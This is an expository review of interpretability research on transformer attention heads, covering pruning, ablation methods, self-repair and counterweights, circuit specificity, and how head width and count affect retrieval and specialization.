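In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues pruned OPT-66B, a Meta language model with 4,608 heads. They ranked the heads by the gradient score and removed them 10% at a time, without retraining. Average accuracy over 14 tasks, mostly question answering and common-sense reasoning, changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone.

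A ranking averaged over the 14 tasks also worked well on a mathematics test that was not among them. It worked less well on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage, so the heads that seem dispensable depend partly on the test. The paper suggests that models like OPT-66B may be undertrained. If so, better-trained models might have fewer dispensable heads.

Removing a head can even improve a model's accuracy. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed single heads from four newer models and tested each altered model on 500 mathematics problems. In a small model specialized for mathematics, removing one head raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16%, but removing a certain head in the first layer brought accuracy close to zero.

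The gains are probably smaller than they look. In the small model, the researchers tested 48 heads and reported accuracy in seven subjects. The largest of those 336 differences will be large even if most of them are noise. Better evidence of gains comes from a system that Nguyen and colleagues trained to choose which head to remove for each question. It beat ordinary random sampling of answers on problems it had not seen in training.

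### Two heads that can each do the job

Suppose that heads A and B can each copy a name from earlier in the text, and that later layers need only one copy. Accuracy might then look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Heads present | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A and B | 95% |
| A only | 95% |
| B only | 95% |
| Neither | 20% |

Removing one head at a time would miss both heads, just as single removals can miss the brain's two reading routes, but removing both together lowers the score by 75 points. The opposite error occurs when a task needs both heads, as in the two-step mechanism behind induction. Removing either head then lowers the score by the full 75 points, so adding the two effects counts the same loss twice.

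The gradient score has the same weakness. Let the error be L = (1 − ξ_A)(1 − ξ_B), which is 0 while either gate is fully open and 1 when both are closed. Its derivative with respect to ξ_A is −(1 − ξ_B), which is zero as long as B is present. Both heads therefore score zero, and a method that ranks heads only once will remove both early. If the researcher recalculates the scores after removing A, B's score rises from 0 to 1 and the method keeps B. Bansal's team ranked the heads of OPT-66B once, and acknowledged that other researchers recalculate the scores.

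Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, argue that earlier methods miss overlap between heads because they score each head in isolation. Their method groups heads with similar attention patterns and keeps the highest-scoring head in each group. When they kept 15% of the 384 heads in a large version of BERT and retrained it briefly, it scored 53.3% on a sentiment classification test, compared with 56.8% for the full model.

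Two rival methods fell to about 31% with the same number of heads, but their models were not retrained after pruning. The strongest rival, which trains the weights and the gates together, reached 52.2% and did slightly better than the new method on a second test. The argument about overlap is sound, but the experiments only modestly support the new method's way of handling it. Grouping heads by attention pattern also ignores their OV circuits.

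### Idle, duplicated or shared

A researcher might be able to prune a head because it is idle and writes almost nothing of use. It might instead be duplicated, so that another head can do its whole job. Or it might share a distributed function, to which many heads contribute and which none could carry out alone. Removing heads in groups can tell these cases apart:

| Group of heads | Remove one | Remove all | Keep only one |
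|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | No change | No change | No change |
| Duplicated | No change | Function lost | No change |
| Sharing a function | Little change | Function lost | Function mostly lost |

Some heads seem to be idle. The softmax forces a head to put its attention somewhere even when nothing is relevant, and many heads then put it on the first token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such heads "dumping grounds" and uses the pattern to decide what to prune. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a small output is a better sign that a head is idle. They tested 14 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and chose which heads to switch off separately for each input. On average, they could switch off 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Attention to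 the first token alone identified fewer than 5%. Idleness therefore probably explains only part of the 70% in OPT-66B, though the models and tests differ.

Duplication probably explains some of the rest. Bansal's team also measured how well each head in OPT-66B could copy tokens in random sequences. The model's total capacity for copying fell steadily as they removed heads, starting with the least important. Those heads could therefore copy, and accuracy presumably held up because enough other heads could too. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a clearer case in a simplified mathematical model of attention. With H heads and F hidden features to detect, about H − F heads could be removed, leaving roughly one per feature.

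The most direct evidence from large models comes from *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025). They fitted a gate to every head in four Llama 3 models to find sets of heads sufficient for a task, and repeated the fit ten times from different random starts. On grammar tasks, around 70% of heads helped in at least one run but no more than 1.5% helped in all ten, so the models apparently contain several sufficient sets with little overlap. On mathematics, between 18% and 38% of heads helped in every run, so a harder task may allow fewer substitutes. The same head could also help or interfere depending on which other heads were active, so a label such as "important for grammar" is incomplete without a list of those heads.

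A function spread across many heads can also look unimportant because accuracy may not change until several of them are removed. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to the score of the correct next token, and the best wrong token has a score of 6.5. Removing any three heads leaves the answer unchanged, and removing a fourth makes it wrong. All ten heads contribute, and no single head could replace the other nine. Accuracy stays the same for the first three removals, but the correct token's lead over the best wrong token shrinks by 1 each time. Pruning studies could be more informative if they reported this margin as well as accuracy.

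In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) studied how removing heads affects models' ability to recite passages from their training data. When they pruned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of GPT-2 small, the margin on memorized passages fell from 7.68 to 3.86, while the margin on other text fell only from 2.02 to 1.76. They removed different sets of heads depending on which of two benchmarks they used, and recitation declined sharply in both cases. They conclude that memorization is spread across the attention layers. Their evidence is correlational, but it fits a function shared across heads better than one confined to a few dedicated "memory heads".

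### What an average score can hide

That pruning was a success by the usual standard. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used learned gates to remove 729 of the model's 1,200 heads while preserving its predictions on Wikipedia text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 10.08 to 9.16, whereas removing 729 heads at random raised it to about 147. Before pruning, the model could recite 5,540 passages, reproducing 32 tokens of each exactly when given the preceding 32. Afterwards it could recite 473, a fall of 91.5%. The loss was welcome in this case, but it could not have been detected from the Wikipedia score.

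A small change can cause such a large loss. If the pruned model had a 7.4% chance of departing from the passage at each token, independently, it would complete 0.926³², or about 8.5%, of the passages, which is the share that survived. Any behaviour that requires many correct steps in a row is fragile in the same way.

Pruning could also remove a rare behaviour that matters for safety while barely changing the average score. This is an inference, because none of these pruning studies tested whether models still refused harmful requests. If a fraction *f* of test prompts call for a refusal, losing all refusals lowers the average score by *f*. With one such prompt in a thousand, the score falls by 0.1 percentage points, well within the 1% that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues allowed. Many benchmarks contain no harmful requests, so their scores wouldn't change at all.

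Learned gates could make this worse. A head that matters only for harmful requests doesn't affect the error on Wikipedia text, so only the penalty for open gates acts on its gate, and training will tend to close it. The gradient score would also rank the head near the bottom. A milder form of this problem has already appeared with ordinary text. Sandoval-Segura's team describes an earlier experiment on Llama 2 7B in which the effect of removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a site for sharing code.

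Anyone who prunes a model therefore needs to test its rare behaviours separately, on prompts that call for them. The test can be fairly small. If a pruned model refuses 300 out of 300 harmful requests, drawn at random from the kind it will receive, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such requests.

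## What removing a single head measures

Pruning studies show how many heads can be removed from a model, but not what each head does. To find that out, researchers usually remove one head or a small group and measure the change on a narrow task. The result depends on what replaces the removed heads and on how later parts of the model respond.

### What to put in the head's place

Suppose one number in a head's output is 5 when the prompt contains a true statement and 1 when it contains a false one. Zero ablation sets the number to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of prompts, which is 3 if half of the statements are true. Resample ablation runs the model on another prompt and copies the value from that run, so the number becomes 5 if that prompt's statement is true and 1 if it is false.

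Zero ablation replaces this head's output with 0, a value the head never produces. It also removes the steady part of the output, which later layers may depend on and which mean ablation keeps. Resample ablation uses only values that the head produces, but a draw may match the original and change nothing, so researchers average over many draws.

With mean ablation, the choice of reference set matters too. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied sentences in which one of two names occurs twice, and took its averages over similar sentences with three different names. Every original sentence repeats a name, so averages over those sentences would have kept the information that a name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task. The researchers had also tried zero ablation, which gave noisy results.

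### A circuit for choosing the right name

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", and the model scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 on average. One simple way to solve the task is to list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Working backwards from the output, the researchers found 26 heads that together do something like this.

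| Type of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it was |
| Previous token and induction | Produce the same record by a two-step route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | At the end of the sentence, pass on that record, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
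| Backup name mover | Raise the score of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find them, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the model. For example, they could replace what one head sends directly to the final scores while every other head still received the first head's original output. This separates a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads.

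Some of the evidence for the three name movers comes from outside the interventions. When the researchers passed names through these heads' OV circuits, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. A head's label can mislead, though. Induction heads elsewhere predict the next token by copying, but in this circuit their output marks a position.

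Under this account, the model rejects whichever name occurs twice, so an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause mistakes. With such a sentence, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead.

### Heads that appeared after the removal

To check that they had found all the name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The gap between the two names' scores fell by only 5%, although by the usual logic of ablation the removal should have ruined the model's performance. Other heads were now raising the right name's score, and the researchers called the eight strongest backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the other two mostly copied the wrong one.

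A common test of a circuit is whether it can do the task when everything outside it is ablated. The 26 heads kept 87% of the original gap. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so this test could not have revealed that they were missing. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If *F* measures performance, *M* is the model, *C* is the circuit and *K* is any set of heads in the circuit, then

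|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In other words, damage should affect the circuit and the model equally. The circuit passed when the researchers chose *K* at random or removed all heads of one type. An automated search for bad cases found sets for which the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. The model could still do most of the task without those heads, and the circuit could not, so even this very detailed account leaves out part of the mechanism.

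Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They removed whole attention layers, not single heads, while the model completed factual statements. In one example, removing layer 18's attention output made layer 20's attention output contribute more to the answer. Some later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less.

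McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score of the chosen token. The total effect is how much removing the layer lowers that score. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because removal deletes the direct contribution and may also harm later layers that use the output.

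Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, made the same comparison for single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, then

self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

so the rest of the model has made up 0.3 of the lost 0.5.

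Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. On some tokens the repair more than made up for what was removed, so the model did better without the head. They think this is a manageable problem for finding circuits, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. But whether a head near the cutoff is included in a circuit may depend on how much repair it happens to get.

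### Repair without a spare part

Some of the repair comes from a step that most analyses ignore. Before a model converts its final vector into scores, it divides the vector by a factor *S* that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides everything else by a smaller factor *S′*, and every remaining contribution counts for more. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the correct token's score as

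Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × Δdirect

where Δdirect is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other head or MLP has changed what it writes.

This explains how heads in the last layer can show self-repair even in models where no attention or MLP layer comes after them. By a rough estimate, normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The type of ablation also matters. For one head that Rushing and Nanda examined closely, the normalization factor shrank on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

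Another part of self-repair comes from what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron, responding to that head, subtracts 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the difference of 0.7 is counted as self-repair. They found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but which ones varied by prompt. When they removed one head from a 160-million-parameter model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

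Rushing and Nanda also consider a more general explanation, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer acts to reduce the remaining error. If the name movers don't supply the name, the signal that a name is needed stays in the stream and a later head responds to it. In support of this, the backup heads move names on some ordinary text, and they start doing so on the names task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, induction and previous token heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

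### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later parts of the model that seem to compensate for a removed head were already working against its signal. Ablation, they say, can't distinguish parts that respond only when the signal is removed from parts that always respond in proportion to it. Deleting the head gives only one data point besides the intact model, and both kinds of response fit two points. Distinguishing them requires measurements at intermediate strengths of the signal.

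The researchers worked with pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. Let *a* be the activation of some unit on the prompt the model is reading, and *a′* its activation on the partner prompt. Then define

m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

The midpoint *m* is what the prompts have in common, and Δ is the difference between them. The experimenter sets the unit to m − λΔ/2, where λ is the dose. A dose of +1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Turning the formula around gives the dose for any replacement value *v*:

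λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

The unit from earlier has an activation of 5 on the true prompt and 1 on the false one. For the true prompt, m = 3 and Δ = −4, so zero ablation is a dose of 2(3 − 0)/(−4) = −1.5. For the false prompt, Δ = 4, so the dose is +1.5.

| Replacement value | Dose on the true prompt | Dose on the false prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 3 (mean ablation) | 0 | 0 |
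| 5 (resampled from a true prompt) | +1 | −1 |
| 1 (resampled from a false prompt) | −1 | +1 |

So zero ablation doesn't remove this unit's signal. On the true prompt, it changes the signal more than a full swap would, so later layers receive a stronger signal that the statement is false than any real false statement would produce. On the false prompt, it makes the correct signal 50% stronger.

Mean ablation works well in this example because the pair is typical. For a pair with activations of 3.6 and 3.4, replacing 3.6 with the mean of 3 would be a dose of −5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in their data when they used means. The experimenter doesn't choose the dose in any of these methods.

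### Standing counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge whether statements were true. In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then set the core to different doses and measured how much various later units contributed.

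To measure a later unit's contribution *E*, they gave it the value it would have on the partner prompt, with the core's dose still in place, and recorded how far the correct verdict's lead fell. A positive *E* means that the unit supports the verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. For doses between −1 and +1, they propose the law

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the strength of its response to the core. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, since it pushes harder against the verdict as the core's signal grows. A unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

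One neuron in Gemma shows how this affects ablation results. On true statements its fitted line is about E = −0.33 − 0.73λ. In the intact model, at a dose of λ = 1, the neuron lowers the correct verdict's lead by 1.06. When the core sits at its midpoint (λ = 0), the neuron lowers the lead by only 0.33. An ablation study would record the difference of 0.73 as self-repair, even though the neuron didn't take over any function and its response to the core was the same throughout.

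The team had chosen the later units from the models' weights alone, looking for those that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Most of the rest had slopes close to zero. The lines, fitted at doses of −1, 0 and +1, also predicted contributions at ±½, with a typical error of about 9% of a unit's range.

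That is good evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't establish an exactly straight line, and a slightly curved line predicted the same points better. The response levels off beyond a full swap, so the law wouldn't apply to the dose of −1.5 in the invented example. The strength of a unit's response could be partly predicted from the weights, by measuring how well the direction the core writes matches the direction the unit reads, but the sign of the response could not.

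Most of this evidence concerns units much smaller than a head, and none of the 68 units is a whole head. Forty-nine are MLP neurons, and one is a singular direction of an MLP. (Singular directions are the independent channels that a weight matrix can be divided into using linear algebra.) The other 18 are single channels or singular directions inside heads, and 16 of those are counterweights.

The evidence on whole heads comes from the names circuit in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues used two of the three name movers as the core and measured the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. In the table, 10.7 means head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero.

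| Head | Role according to Wang and colleagues | Slope γ | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
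| 10.6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | No |

Head 10.7 responds most to losing the name movers, accounting for about 70% of the sum of the seven slopes, though nobody had labelled it a backup. McDougall and colleagues had already found that it lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict. When the name movers no longer promote "Mary", it has less to suppress, so it compensates only by opposing the answer less.

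A head with a negative slope can still favor the right name overall, because the part of its contribution that doesn't depend on the core can be positive and larger. This fits Wang's finding that half the backup heads already resembled name movers. The name movers seem to affect later heads by influencing where they attend. Later heads responded more when the weights fed the name movers' output more strongly into their queries, but the keys and values showed no such relationship.

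The count of seven is less certain than the overall pattern. If the researchers leave the unmodified model out of the fit, two of the seven no longer qualify, and the fit now includes one head that comes before the core and so can't respond to it. Under another reasonable way of measuring the baseline, all ten qualify. Head 11.10's response is curved because the head depends on the core largely through 10.7, and the response becomes nearly straight when the researchers also control 10.7.

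### What the dose account changes

Rushing and Nanda had already described the release of opposition as one cause of self-repair. The newer work adds the intermediate doses and the claim that this cause is general. That claim is plausible for the tasks tested, but they were only a true-or-false judgement and one small circuit. Ahmad and colleagues say they can't rule out units that do nothing in the intact model but switch on after damage. The account is easy to test because a single such unit would be a counterexample in its setting.

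Normalization also plays a smaller role in this account, explaining at most 4.5% of the compensation that the team checked, far below the earlier estimate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a swap replaces one realistic value with another and doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector.

If a head adds 1 to a score and a counterweight subtracts 0.7, an explanation of the intact model should include both, and it would be wrong to call the counterweight a reserve. On this account, nothing in the model has to adjust when the head is removed, whereas the songbirds that regained their song after brain damage needed time for the rest of the brain to adjust.

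Under either description, deleting the head lowers the score by 0.3 rather than 1, so the immediate result is the same for someone who wants to remove a behaviour. But researchers could map standing opposition in advance, and they could check a mean ablation for extreme doses before drawing conclusions from it. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that counterweights also explain why refusals partly return after researchers remove a signal for refusal, but they have not tested this.

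### Whether a circuit recurs, and only for its own task

Even when an ablation correctly identifies the parts that matter on a set of prompts, a circuit made of those parts may vary from one prompt to the next, or matter just as much for unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured both in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition, the names task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the 10% of heads and MLP blocks that mattered most. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of its examples.

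These circuits were consistent across examples. With the main selection method, the task's circuit covered 89% of the parts selected for a typical example, compared with only 4% for circuits made of single MLP neurons. Removing a circuit of heads and MLP blocks usually did much more damage than removing a random set of the same size and mix.

But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit did. For neurons, the difference was 29 points. Replacing zero ablation with mean ablation barely changed these results. To show that a "circuit for addition" is specific to addition, researchers therefore need to show that removing it lowers accuracy on addition more than removing either random heads or another task's circuit does.

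Heads made up between 51% and 74% of each task's circuit in the Llama and Qwen models, and at most 17% in the two Gemma models. The researchers looked for parts common to all six circuits in Llama 3.2 3B and found 17, only three of which were heads. One mostly attends to the start of the prompt. Another attends to whatever the task is about, such as the digits in addition problems and the names in the names task. The third divides its attention between the start and the body of the prompt, and in multiple-choice questions it attends to the answer labels.

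Heads appear mostly where the circuits differ, but they may not be task-specific. Removing only the parts that one circuit had and another lacked usually hurt other tasks as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%. These experiments removed heads and MLP blocks together, so they don't show how specific the heads would be by themselves.

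The choice of method can affect which parts end up in a circuit more than the choice of task does. Two methods produced circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined parts, while the main method produced circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 56%.

Even when two circuits differ, they may not represent different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence of random words, but some circuits were extracted using common words and others using rare ones. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. Yet connections found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough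 to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

The same methods did detect a real difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules, so the tests could find one. Repeating the extraction with new words of the same frequency also gave different circuits that worked equally well. Makou and colleagues infer that these methods pick one of many equivalent circuits, and they recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

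They also found that a circuit defined only as a list of components can appear more accurate than it is. Many studies test such a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of the selected heads and MLP blocks, including connections that the method had rejected. Keeping all these connections raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A short list of heads can therefore seem to reproduce a behaviour that depends largely on connections the proposed explanation leaves out.

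## Training models with fewer, wider or more numerous heads

Designers choose how many heads a model has before training begins, so researchers can change the number and width of the heads, train again, and see which functions reappear. If a function such as retrieving a name from earlier text belongs to heads, it should reappear in a model with half as many heads, each twice as wide, but if a head is only an arbitrary division of the model, what it does should depend on its width.

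### Dividing a fixed width

Designers usually keep the number of heads times the head dimension constant. The Llama model has 32 heads of 128 dimensions, which multiply to its width of 4,096. A model with 8 heads of 512 dimensions or 128 heads of 32 would have the same width and number of parameters, and would take about the same compute to run. With 8 heads, a layer can form only 8 attention patterns at each position, but each QK circuit can use 512 dimensions of the residual stream to determine where its head attends.

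Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, proved that a head whose dimension *d* is smaller than the number of tokens *n* cannot produce every attention pattern, because its *n* by *n* table of scores has rank at most *d*. If *d* is at least *n* and the token vectors are linearly independent, a suitable choice of W_Q and W_K can produce any pattern of positive weights.

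They tested this on the large version of BERT, which has a width of 1,024 and was trained mostly on sequences of 128 tokens. With more than eight heads, each head is narrower than the sequence is long. Scores on a reading comprehension test fell from 90.9 with 8 heads to 90.6 with 16 and 90.5 with 32. This decline fits the theorem but is tiny. Some models now process texts thousands of times longer than their heads are wide, so they evidently don't need every possible attention pattern.

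In *Talking-Heads Attention*, Shazeer, Lan and colleagues (2020) found that the best head width was far below the length of the text. They trained Google's T5 model on inputs of 512 tokens, holding the number of attention parameters constant. Prediction error (log-perplexity) fell from 1.695 with 6 heads to 1.669 with 24 heads of 32 dimensions, then rose to 1.682 with 48 heads of 16 dimensions.

They also tried a design that mixes the heads' scores before the softmax and their weights after it, so the numbers of query-key sets, softmaxes and value sets can differ. With six of each, the error was 1.659. Raising only the number of softmaxes to 24 lowered it to 1.641, while dividing the queries, keys and values into 24 narrower sets and keeping six softmaxes raised it to 1.667. This supports the earlier argument that the softmax is what makes a head a separate unit. But in this design every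 attention pattern depends on all the query-key sets, so a researcher has no self-contained head to remove.

Widening a head cannot always replace adding another head with its own softmax. Suppose a head reads two bits and averages a vector v₀ for each 0 and v₁ for each 1. Its output is v₀ for 00, v₁ for 11, and a point on the line between them for 01 or 10. However wide the head is, no linear classifier can separate the mixed cases from both ends of the line. Two heads can solve the problem if one detects whether either bit is 1 and the other detects whether both are. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (Hsu and Xu, 2026) extends this known result to *n* bits, where the number of heads times the degree of a polynomial classifier must be at least *n*. Hsu and Xu also prove that if linear classifiers must recover both the smallest and the largest number in a list,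 one head needs exponentially more dimensions or numerical precision than two heads. These results apply to a single layer followed by a simple classifier, and an MLP could do more with the same output.

### Retrieval heads at three widths

The most direct test of what happens to a function when heads change size concerns retrieval heads. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced the term for heads that find requested information in a long text. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that it answered. A head scored a hit whenever the model generated a token of the needle and the head's most attended token was that same token in the hidden sentence. The head's retrieval score is

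number of needle tokens with a hit / number of tokens in the needle

averaged over about 600 tests. A head that scored above 0.1 counted as a retrieval head, and between 3% and 6% of heads did so in every model. Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads brought accuracy on the needle test below 50%, while switching off random heads did much less damage.

In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then 8 billion more in sequences of 262,144. Three quarters of the attention layers attended only to the previous 512 tokens and were the same in every version. In the other layers, which attended to the whole text, the researchers used heads of 128, 256 or 512 dimensions and adjusted the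 number of heads to keep the parameter count equal. They tested the models on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that include finding "needles" inserted in a text and tracking variables, at lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens.

| After long-context training | 128 dimensions | 256 dimensions | 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER score, 0.6B (mean of three runs) | 31.3 | 35.5 | 41.2 |
| RULER score, 3B (one run) | 35.9 | 36.7 | 50.9 |
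| Training loss, 0.6B | 1.911 | 1.888 | 1.912 |
| Training loss, 3B | 1.677 | 1.673 | 1.665 |
| Full-attention heads, 0.6B | 96 | 48 | 24 |
| Retrieval heads, 0.6B (mean) | 7.0 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Retrieval heads as a share, 0.6B | 7.3% | 17.4% | 26.4% |

The widest heads retrieved best at both sizes, though the training loss hardly differed. After further training on instructions, the 3B models also averaged similar scores on eight short-text tests: 49.7, 48.6 and 50.5.

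Most of the benefit of wider heads seems to come from the QK circuit. Tokui and colleagues also trained 0.6B models with eight heads per full-attention layer and different widths for the QK and OV circuits. Models with 512 dimensions for queries and keys and 128 for values averaged 37.8 on RULER. Models with the widths reversed averaged 31.3, no better than models whose heads had 128 dimensions throughout. This fits the low-rank argument if narrow queries and keys make it hard to pick out one position among many thousands.

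The size of the effect is uncertain. One 0.6B run with 128 dimensions scored 40.1, and one with 512 dimensions scored 35.6. If 3B runs vary as much as the smaller ones, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of nearly 10 points, so chance could explain a good part of the 15-point gap. The widest heads had the highest average at every text length and both model sizes, which is better evidence for the effect.

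Another experiment suggests that much of wider heads' advantage comes from outside their own weights. It repeated the long-context training of the 0.6B models with all the query, key, value and output matrices frozen. Compared with the same models before this training (with their attention scores rescaled for long texts), retrieval improved by 0.0, 4.0 and 7.4 points for heads of 128, 256 and 512 dimensions. Training those matrices too added only about two points at each width. The embeddings and MLPs had apparently adapted to produce representations that wider heads could use better.

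### Constant count or constant share

The average number of retrieval heads in the 0.6B models stayed between six and nine as the heads became fewer and wider. If retrieval took up a fixed share of the heads, the number would have fallen from 7.0 in the models with the narrowest heads to 3.5 and then to about 1.8. Even the run with the fewest retrieval heads had three before the long-context training and four afterwards. This favours the view that retrieval is a real function that needs several separate softmaxes, whatever their width.

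But the threshold allows another explanation. A head passes if it scores 0.1, so it may use most of its capacity for something else. When 24 heads do the work of 96, each probably has more jobs, and more of them may pass for that reason alone. Conversely, narrow heads that each retrieve a little could all fall below the threshold. The score also depends only on where a head attends, so a head could pass without its OV circuit copying anything.

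Wu and colleagues found that roughly the same share of heads, about 5%, were retrieval heads in models with very different head counts. Those models also differed in size and training, so this result doesn't contradict the newer one. Larger models may develop more retrieval heads because they have more capacity. We would need to vary model size and head dimension separately, with several runs of each, to know what determines the number of retrieval heads.

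### When heads become different from one another

More heads can also mean more varied heads. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, trained small models of a modified design on school materials, with a fixed width of 512 and between 4 and 16 heads. The loss fell slightly, from 2.86 to 2.80, while their measure of specialization doubled from 0.42 to 0.85. The measure is

specialization = average over pairs of heads of (1 − cosine similarity of their mean attention patterns)

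so it is high when heads attend to different places. The patterns also became sharper as the number of heads rose, and sharp patterns overlap less. Two heads that attend evenly to the same ten tokens have a similarity of 1. If each concentrates on a different one of the ten, their similarity drops to 0, whether or not they do different jobs.

Another reason for caution is that heads may have distinct attention patterns without having learned distinct features. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained a small version of BERT on datasets of different sizes and found that heads tracking grammatical relations appeared quite suddenly as the amount of data grew. They then analysed a simplified model in which heads must find one informative token among noise, and found that specialization begins at a sharp threshold in the amount of data. Below that threshold,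 the heads' attention patterns can already differ because each head fits accidental features of the training examples.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* gives a related theory of training in which all the heads first learn what the signals have in common, then separate, learning the strongest distinguishing feature first and weaker ones later. Ordinary softmax heads end up with combinations of features rather than one feature each. With two features *e* and *f*, for example, four heads learn *e* + *f*, *e* − *f*, −*e* + *f* and −*e* − *f*. Heads tended to learn single features when the softmax was modified to normalize over all the heads together. Similarly, ordinary heads mixed together images of different handwritten digits, while the modified heads kept them apart.

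So even when the features are real and the heads have specialized, heads may not match features one to one, and whether they do can depend on the normalization. The theory covers a single layer that averages its heads equally and has no learned output matrices, so we can't infer from it how common such mixtures are in language models.

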